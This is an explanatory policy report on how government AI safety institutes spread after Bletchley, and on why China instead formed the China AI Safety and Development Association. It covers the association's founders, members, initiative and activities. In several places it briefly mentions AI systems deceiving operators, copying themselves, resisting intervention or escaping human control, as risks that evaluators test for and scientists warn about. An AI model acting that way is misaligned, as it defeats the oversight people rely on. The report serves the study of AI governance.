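# Why China has no government AI safety institute: the China AI Safety and Development Association and what the case shows about how the model spread

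## What an AI safety institute is and how the model spread

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models, researches their risks and exchanges findings with similar bodies in other countries. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, and other governments followed. China signed the summit's declaration but did not create a government body by that name. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad.

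Observers disagree about whether the association means that China adopted the model late or chose not to adopt it. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as an institute.

### Three functions and a missing power

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, ministers gave the new body three core functions. The first was evaluation, meaning structured tests of what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards hold. Early tests were to cover four areas:

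- capabilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon
- effects on society such as manipulation and bias
- the resistance of safeguards to people trying to break them
- loss of control, where testers would look for signs that a system could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

Catastrophic risk is the specialist term for the possibility of very large-scale harm from advanced AI. The standard examples are AI helping people make biological weapons and humans losing control of AI systems.

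The second function was research, including research on testing methods, since evaluators can underestimate what a system can do. The third was information exchange. Ministers wanted voluntary channels between the institute and companies, academics, regulators, the public and other governments.

They also explained why the state should do this work. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, so a public body could act as a go-between.

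Ministers also said that the institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It has no legal power to compel access to models for testing and relies on the goodwill of developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Their paper, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describes how in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. It is unclear how much access the institute lost in the meantime. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but the institute did disclose that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States its Mythos 5.1 model.

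Testing in the United States is voluntary too. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework should not be read as a licensing scheme, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in November 2026 to make such reviews compulsory, but it would send the models to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, rather than to the successor to the American safety institute. The European Union is the main exception to the pattern. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, takes part in the institutes' joint work and also enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.

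Beyond these common features, the bodies differ widely. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, define an institute more loosely, as any government-backed organisation with a responsibility for reducing AI risks. Some bodies that meet this definition work mainly on privacy, bias or abusive images, and others on catastrophic risk. The British and American institutes were new organisations, while Canada, France and India divided the work among several existing bodies. Defining institutes by function covers this variety better than defining them by legal form, but it also includes bodies that do the work under another name, which specialists call functional equivalents.

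### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The model spread alongside a series of summits. At Bletchley, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the US institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one, in a statement accompanying the UK government's announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Singer and colleagues count 29 parties that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the European Union and China.

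South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. The Australian government traces the institutes' formal cooperation to a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released there on 21 May. The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of that statement and held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. China was not one of its ten members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

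The network's members committed to aligning their research, testing and guidance in their mission statement, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged them in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to go further and seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents that set out how companies will handle severe risks.

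Singer and colleagues report that ten jurisdictions had launched an institute by the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The network also has ten members, but they are not the same ten. India, for example, announced an institute in January 2025 but does not belong to the network, so membership is a poor measure of who has adopted the model. The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit's name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

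Between February and December 2025, the first two institutes and the network that joined them also dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, days after the Paris summit. The Chinese association adopted the word that same month. A few months later, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". At a meeting in San Diego in December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

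The network has continued its work under the new name with the same ten members, who met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. This technical advice is useful, but much narrower than the consensus on company safety frameworks that Adan and colleagues had hoped for.

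The American body has fared worse. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still evaluates advanced models, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. But it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress allots it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Of the three founding functions, only information exchange has visibly suffered. A country can therefore adopt the model and later hollow it out, which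 matters when comparing countries that have an institute with those that don't.

### How policies travel between governments

Political scientists call this kind of spread policy diffusion, which means that one government's choice of a policy or institution changes the likelihood that others choose it. If ten governments independently adopted the same response to a new technology, that would not be diffusion.

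Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) found evidence of all four in the spread of antismoking rules among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett's *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) sorted research on how policies spread between countries in much the same way.

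Learning means that a government looks at a policy's results elsewhere and adopts it because it seems to work. The closest example among the institutes is a tool called Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. British testers built it, and several other national institutes, including the American one, now use it.

Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, means copying a respected government or a peer group without much regard to results. Emulators focus on who adopted a policy first, rather than on the policy itself as learners do. France and India may have done this. When they announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might escape human control, one of the concerns that had prompted the first institutes.

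Competition means adopting a policy to avoid losing business or influence to other governments. British ministers wrote in 2023 that their institute would make the UK a global hub for safety research, and any government with the same ambition had a reason to build its own.

Coercion means that a stronger state or an international body imposes the choice or attaches rewards and penalties to it. There is no clear case of one government pushing another to create an institute. The White House's request to withhold models from British testers comes closest, but it shows only that Washington has leverage over an existing institute.

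These mechanisms are hard to tell apart because each can produce the same sequence of dates. A government that announces an institute just before a summit may have learned from the British, wanted to look like its peers, or hoped to attract researchers. Usually the only way to tell is to read how officials argued for the decision, and governments seldom publish those records.

### Why a country without an institute is informative

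Governments that set up an AI safety institute are easy to study because the institute has a founding date, a budget and officials who give interviews. But studying only these governments cannot show what distinguishes them from those that did not set one up.

If all ten governments with an institute by February 2025 signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit, looking only at those ten would show a perfect match between attending and building an institute. But twenty-nine parties signed, so at least nineteen of them had no institute fifteen months later. Attendance may still have made adoption more likely, but testing that requires comparing the signatories that built an institute with those that did not, and both groups with countries that did not attend.

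A country with no developers of advanced models and few researchers working on their risks has an obvious reason to go without an institute. That reason does not apply to China. Its companies build models that compete internationally, some of its scientists have voiced concern about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s, and it attended the Bletchley summit. Because China resembles the early adopters in these ways, its differences from them are possible causes of its not having an institute. But there are several differences, and we cannot tell from one country which of them mattered.

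There are three competing explanations for how the model spread. The summit explanation is that countries created institutes because they took part in the international AI summits. The geopolitical explanation is that alliances and rivalries decided which countries adopted the model and which ones the network admitted. The domestic-fit explanation is that a country's existing institutions determine whether it adopts the model, alters it or goes without it. The first two concern how the idea reaches a country and the pressures that come with it. Domestic fit concerns what happens afterward, so it could be true alongside either of the others.

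### The Chinese agencies and the word anquan

China already had several bodies working on AI risk when the first institutes appeared. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under MIIT, tests AI models. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issues the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

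Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, searched public sources for government-linked Chinese institutions whose work resembled that of the British and American institutes. None of the organisations they listed did all of that work. They recommended CAICT for talks on evaluation and TC260 for talks on standards. They also picked out two government-backed research institutions, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and a policy institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

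The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives "national security" and "cybersecurity" as examples of Chinese compounds that contain it. The same word can translate both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute", so the British change of name is barely visible in Chinese. The term is also politically important because Xi Jinping has made the balance between *anquan* and development one of his core messages.

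CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, five years before Bletchley and before the international field of AI safety took its present shape. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Singer and colleagues note are mainly meant to keep politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. Because the term is ambiguous, a British official who asks a Chinese counterpart about safety testing may get a truthful yes that refers to a different kind of test.

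## How proposals for a Chinese institute ended in an association

### Early concern among scientists

Some well-placed Chinese scientists were writing about loss of control over AI before any government had an institute to study it. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. He and his co-authors argued that AGI might keep improving itself until it far outstripped human abilities, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) points out that Western researchers had been making this argument for years. Gao's paper stood out because he sat on several government advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI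 for the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials.

The same concern appeared that September in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. One of the six norms included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan treats this as the first hint that worries about advanced AI were entering policy, but a faint one, because the norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. The binding rules that the CAC issued over the following year, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, dealt with online content. In October 2023 Xi Jinping gave the phrase about human control the backing of the top leadership by repeating it in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules.

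Chinese scientists were also signing international warnings. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the American research nonprofit MIRI, lists both signatures. Other leading Chinese academics and some industry figures also signed the extinction statement, according to Singer and colleagues.

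The most regular contact came through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The first took place in Oxford in October 2023. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted the next in March 2024, and participants there called for red lines in AI development (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

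These signatures committed only the signatories, but the scientists worked close to the state. When BAAI made AI risk a focus of its June 2023 conference, the vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. Five months later, Wu led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley.

### Four people with access to government

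Singer and colleagues credit the association to a small group of policy entrepreneurs, people who use expertise and connections to get the government to adopt an idea. Academics in China are well placed to do this. Sheehan notes that they fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, whereas technology executives often dominate the debate in the United States. Four people stand out in the association's history, and each had a different kind of access.

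Andrew Yao's influence came from prestige. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he created an undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded some of the country's leading AI start-ups. He has since taken Chinese citizenship, and Xi has written him a public letter of praise. He is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Sheehan thinks his views carry significant weight in policy circles.

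Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and he heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In October 2023 he and Yao joined Western scientists in a paper on extreme AI risks, asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

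Fu Ying used to be a vice foreign minister, and few women have ever risen as high in China's foreign ministry. At Tsinghua she leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies her as honorary chair of Xue's institute, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her as a signatory of the Beijing statement and two later ones. She brought diplomatic experience to the group, which mattered because the association's main work would be to represent China abroad.

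Zeng Yi had access to policymakers through committees. He sits on the national expert committee that Xue chaired, served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, and has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. From September 2024 the Beijing city government also supported him, putting him in charge of a new institute.

All four could present ideas to officials, but none ran a ministry. A state-backed national body therefore needed someone else's approval, and nobody has published a record of that decision.

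### Calls for an institute in the summer of 2024

According to Singer and colleagues, the founding of the British and American institutes in November 2023 made some of these thinkers want a counterpart in China. They cite no source for this claim, so it presumably rests on the dozens of interviews they conducted for their paper.

The first public sign they mention came in June 2024, at BAAI's next annual conference. Several Chinese members of a panel on AI safety expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese institute in response to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter. Their enthusiasm fell well short of a proposal, but they expressed it in public at the conference of a government-backed body.

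In July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to establish an institute so that it could take part in the growing international network. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written by Elmgren and Guest that November, reports the appeal but does not name the conference where the two men made it. It was probably the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai, where both appeared that month. Zhang took part in a forum there on 5 July, according to the forum's host, Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety.

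In his speech at WAIC, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Gao Wen, who had warned of catastrophe in 2021, was calmer and described AGI as a distant possibility.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers also released a report at the conference, with Xue as lead drafter. They argued that governments should treat the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods, paying for them and sharing them through international networks of safety institutions. China would need at least one such institution to take part.

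### What the Third Plenum decided

A few weeks later the party leadership made a statement with far more authority and much less detail. In the decision from the July 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set the direction of economic and social policy, party leaders called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". That is the party's official English version, which Sheehan translates more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

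The clause's position helps explain its meaning. It appears in the national security part of the decision, under public security governance. It follows items on food and drug safety and the prevention of biological risks, and comes immediately after a call for stronger cybersecurity. AI-generated content is mentioned briefly in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to disasters or epidemics, and were not using *anquan* here to mean control of what AI systems write.

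They left most other things open, including which risks they had in mind, which agency would be responsible and what supervision would involve. Later commentary did not settle the matter:

- An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations.
- A senior official from Jiangsu province, writing in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.
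- Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, told the state news agency Xinhua in August that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuses he listed were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*.

The leaders also said nothing about an institute. They asked for supervision and regulation, which the British and American institutes had no power to carry out. New rules from the CAC could have met the request as well as a new testing body. Singer and colleagues report that some observers still took the clause as a sign that the top leadership cared about the risks of the most advanced systems. That can only have helped those who wanted an institute.

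The official measures that followed were different. In February 2025 the government listed AI safety among the risks to monitor in its revised national emergency plan. Three days later the Politburo grouped AI with disaster prevention and food safety at a study session. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) interprets both as steps to carry out the plenum's decision.

### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

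In 2024, the government made no official statement about creating an institute, but rumours circulated all year that it was seriously considering one, as Sheehan wrote that August. Between June and September, four possible candidates appeared.

| Name | First public | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Network | June 2024 | Zeng Yi announced it |
| Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory | 8 July 2024 | Several bureaus of the Shanghai government, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a city body that tests and certifies information security |
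| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 3 September 2024 | Several bureaus of the Beijing government; Zeng as head, and Wei Kai of CAICT as his deputy |
| China AI Development and Safety Research Network | September 2024 | Unknown; the name was on a slide that Zeng showed at the United Nations |

The two city bodies are well documented, including their founding dates and partners. Whether they were bidding for national status is a matter of interpretation. Elmgren and Guest thought they were plainly "vying for a promotion to the national level". Their evidence was that the Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", using the usual English abbreviation for an AI safety institute, and that it hosted the British institute for a meeting in October.

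Zeng's role is harder to interpret because he was connected to three of the four names. On 3 September, the day the city launched his institute, he told a seminar in Beijing that preventing AI risks was not a matter of countries competing for international influence, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024). Later that month he signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024) as director of Beijing-AISI, urging countries to prepare together for catastrophic risks. Yet on the UN slide, according to Singer and colleagues, he presented a national research network as China's rough counterpart to an AI safety institute.

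The name on the slide is the same as DigiChina's translation of the Chinese name under which the association launched in Paris. A website with that Chinese name was online by September 2024, though it identified no people or organisations. Someone had therefore settled on the name about five months before the launch. The slide may have shown the association at an early stage, or a separate plan whose name the founders later took over.

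The association's founders left out both city bodies, which looked the most like foreign institutes. But they included the parent organisations, which were the institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences where Zeng is a professor and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose governance centre had helped to set up the Shanghai body.

Meanwhile, Yao and Zhang, members of the same circle, helped to convene the third of the International Dialogues in Venice from 5 to 8 September. Concordia AI reported that the participants urged states to develop domestic authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks, and to set up agreements and institutions through which those authorities could coordinate. China had no obvious body to serve as such an authority.

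Most of what happened in the autumn is known only from rumour. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese organisations debating an institute's form, leadership and membership. They also mention several signs, towards the end of the year, that an official national body was coming. They cite nothing for either claim, so both probably rest on their interviews. Elmgren and Guest had written in November 2024 that similar manoeuvring "may be happening", but they wrote the later paper with Singer, so this is not independent confirmation.

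According to DigiChina, Chinese and foreign AI policy experts in Beijing observed in late October and early November that nobody had yet announced China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Later in November, as the international network met without China, Elmgren and Guest suggested that any future Chinese institute might combine existing bodies into a consortium. An organization roughly like that appeared three months later.

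### The launch in Paris

DigiChina had found the association's website by 6 February 2025, before the founders presented the association. The site was only in English and had many broken links. The official list of side events for the Paris summit described the association as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

Fu Ying spoke about the association on 10 February, the day before its launch, at a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. She shared the session with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. Asked why China had not established an AI safety institute, she said it had created a government-supported network that was equivalent to other countries' institutes. She added that many government departments, institutions and companies in China worked on AI safety, and that China had a network instead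 of a research institute so that all of them could take part. Her own centre, Tsinghua CISS, published her remarks as *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI* (2025).

The association was launched on 11 February at an official side event of the summit. The fullest account is *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by the Institute for AI International Governance, one of the organisers. The association hosted the event, and Xue's institute organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. More than 150 people registered to attend.

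Xue, who chaired the event, said that the association brought China's expertise together to implement Xi's 2023 initiative and would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with AI safety institutes around the world. He thus linked it to Chinese policy as well as to the foreign institutes it was modelled on. Yao spoke about the growth of safety research in China and the need for international cooperation. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, and Hu Guodong, who directs an MIIT laboratory for evaluating AI systems, also spoke. Tegmark, speaking eight months after the panel in Beijing, argued that powerful AI systems should have to pass strict safety evaluations before deployment.

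The organisers, like Fu, claimed government support, but no official confirmed it at the time. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation to the summit as Xi's envoy, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, describes the delegation as low-key. Concordia AI noted that government representatives had not yet publicly endorsed the association, although state media covered the launch extensively. Such coverage would be unlikely if the leadership had objected. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called the association "semi-governmental". Singer and colleagues could only suggest that the support might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency.

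On 12 February Fu made her case to a wider audience in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) again called the network equivalent to other countries' institutes and said that the founders had established it "with government support". Fu also repeated that it allowed everyone to participate, but left out the contrast she had drawn in Paris between the network and a research institute. A reader could easily conclude that China had built the same thing as Britain and the United States under a slightly different name.

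Much of the article is about rivalry with the United States. Fu described Chinese concern about AI safety on three levels: problems with the AI already in use, the risks of future systems, and geopolitical interference, where she complained of American efforts to block China's technological progress. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, in Beijing in 2019 that people should be able to keep AI under control if the two countries worked together with the rest of humanity. But if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She also defended the open-source models that most Chinese developers favour, arguing that outsiders can find their flaws sooner. Bengio had objected in Paris that bad actors could misuse such models, though he granted that openness made problems easier to spot.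 Fu wrote that few people could see much promise for scientific cooperation between China and the United States.

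## What the association is and what it has done

Fu Ying had told foreign readers that the network was equivalent to other countries' institutes. Researchers who looked for it found eight member institutions, a telephone number and a website that listed some experts, but no director, staff or budget.

### Eight member institutions

All eight members existed before the association, and each has kept its own identity and work. DigiChina took the list from the association's website in February 2025. The same eight names appear in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a July news report from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, so there is no sign that any of them has left. Singer and colleagues sort the members into universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under MIIT.

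| Member | Kind of institution | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | The contact address, several of the founders, and institutes for AI research and AI policy |
| Peking University | University | No published account of a specific role |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | A well-known annual conference, safety evaluations, and joint testing with Singapore |
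| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research centre | Its own advanced models and OpenCompass, a platform for testing models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute led by Andrew Yao | Help with organising the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi and his work on AI ethics and governance |
| CAICT | Research body under MIIT | Safety tests and the companies' safety commitments |
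| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research body under MIIT | Experience in coordinating industry groups |

CCID, which had played only a small part in international discussions of AI policy, is the member that most surprised Singer and colleagues. Most of its work is for industry. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and one of its arms offers testing and other services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might provide the association with administrative support, as it seems to do for industry groups, or might speak for economic development among members who care more about safety. They have no direct evidence for either explanation. The association's later events slightly support the second, because CCID's head spoke in 2025 while Tsinghua did much of the organising.

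In practice, the association is centred on Tsinghua. Its website lists an address and telephone number at the university. Singer and colleagues think Yao, Xue Lan and Fu, all of Tsinghua, could form part of a secretariat if the association ever created one.

The website named ten experts but gave none of them a role. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) identifies several of them, including Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng Yi. Wei and Zeng also ran the Beijing city institute, which the founders had left out of the association. Fu, who did the most to explain the association to foreigners, was not on the list.

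### Staff and money

The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues. In June 2025 they could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the association. They reported no change that October in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which is largely a shorter version of their earlier paper.

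In February, Geopolitechs had similarly described the association as a loose network, "not even a concrete organization", with no secretariat or executive body. It also doubted that a list of leading institutions would achieve much without an agenda, authority and resources. It suggested that the loose form might mean that no institution led the field, and that the government either had not decided what it wanted or was content to leave things as they were.

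All of these observers relied on public information, and the association has not published accounts or an organisation chart. Tsinghua evidently lends it people and premises. The association's members also employ many researchers, some of whom work on safety, so China has much more capacity for such work than the association alone suggests. But the association has no known staff of its own who could test a model, whereas the British institute does.

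The association's website still had no Chinese version in October 2025, though a body that expected to advise Chinese companies or answer questions from the Chinese public would normally have one. Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI, including those with other countries' institutes, and that it also gives the government some advice.

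### An association in English and a network in Chinese

The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association", puts safety ahead of development and drops "research". This makes the body sound more formally organized in English than in Chinese, because an association usually has members and officers, while a network can be little more than a list of contacts.

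Singer and colleagues think the choice of names was strategic. Putting "safety" before "development" appeals to foreign audiences, while the reverse order suits a government whose main aim is economic growth. "Association" may also have been a way to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Some evidence suggests that the English name was simply unsettled. The Institute for AI International Governance's English report of the Paris launch used "China AI Development and Safety Association" in the headline and "China AI Safety and Development Association" at the end. Fu used "network" in her newspaper article the same day. If the founders chose the word order to appeal to foreigners, not everyone involved was using it consistently yet.

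The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, which needs no special explanation given Xi's message about balancing the two. The 2023 rules on generative AI also call for equal emphasis on both. Readers in China would probably have noticed if safety had come first.

### The six points of the Paris initiative

At the launch the association presented a document called the *Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development*. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. The association made six proposals:

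1. **Global governance.** The United Nations should be the main forum for consultation, while national AI safety institutes promote dialogue on common risks and share good practice. Countries should be able to keep track of the most advanced systems and stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
2. **Misuse.** Countries should work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
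3. **Substantial risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, set up early warning for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and spend more on safety research.
4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments should share information about safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Countries should create international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks, and should exchange technical tools.
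6. **Help for developing countries.** The leading AI countries should provide infrastructure, platforms for testing safety, and policy exchanges.

Only the proposal on substantial risks mentions catastrophic risk by name, referring to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The proposal on global governance reflects the same worry in its aim of stopping dangerous models from spreading or operating. Terrorists could also cause a catastrophe with AI, but the association listed them alongside disinformation and did not mention biological or chemical weapons. The expert panels could work on risks of any size. The proposals on transparency and on developing countries are general.

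Singer and colleagues see the association as a return to the concern with catastrophic risk that motivated the earliest institutes. The published views of Yao, Xue and Zeng support this reading better than the initiative does, because only a small part of the initiative deals with catastrophic risk.

The English and Chinese texts differ in places. In English the association asked for "early warning thresholds" for potentially catastrophic systems, but in Chinese only for early warning (预警), which doesn't require a level fixed in advance. The English text also mentions the manipulation of public opinion, which is absent from the Chinese. But the Chinese text makes the expert panels responsible for testing and evaluation (测试评估), where the English has only the vaguer "assessment". Hurried translation is at least as likely an explanation as a wish to sound cautious at home and ambitious abroad,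 which would probably have made the English more ambitious throughout.

The association's preamble noted that other countries had set up safety organisations "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting". Singer and colleagues compare this to the British institute's three founding functions, but the match is only partial, because the British list had information exchange instead of standard setting. The preamble also describes "safety research networks" as one of the forms these organisations take, so the association was counting itself among them.

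Every proposal is addressed to governments, scientists or the international community. The association did not promise to test models itself, and it asked nothing specific of Chinese developers.

### The first safety plenary in Shanghai

The association's first major public activity after its launch was a three-hour plenary session called "Development and Safety", which it organised at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. The previous year's main forums covered global governance, industrial development and science.

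The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Xue and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, warned that people could use advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning mattered in China because of CAICT's role in testing, standards and policy advice.

Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the session that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI counts this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement also fits the earlier guess by Singer and colleagues that the commission sponsored the association, although he did not say which part of the government he meant.

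Singer and colleagues wrote in June that the conference would be an early test of the association's influence, which they would judge by how seriously top leaders engaged with the risks of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang said in his opening speech that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of the year before. The number of forums on AI safety and governance across the whole conference rose only from 15 to 16, so the association had given the subject a more prominent place without making it a larger part of the programme. Some concrete commitments followed, but they were voluntary.

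The association's influence is hard to separate from that of its leading figures. In the same week, Yao, Xue and Fu signed the "Shanghai Consensus" at the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety, which they could have done without the association. The signatories warned that future systems might deceive humans and escape their control, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

Claims about the association's influence on the top leadership have a similar problem. Singer and colleagues took a recent speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the association's circle might be influencing the country's leaders. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". But the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. Zheng told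 WAIC in July that AI might develop beyond human control once it was in charge of its own training. Worry about advanced AI had evidently spread beyond the association's members, so the Politburo's language could have come from elsewhere.

### The companies' safety commitments

The plenary's most specific product was a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made before the association existed. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by MIIT with CAICT as its secretariat, released the first version in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed it. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

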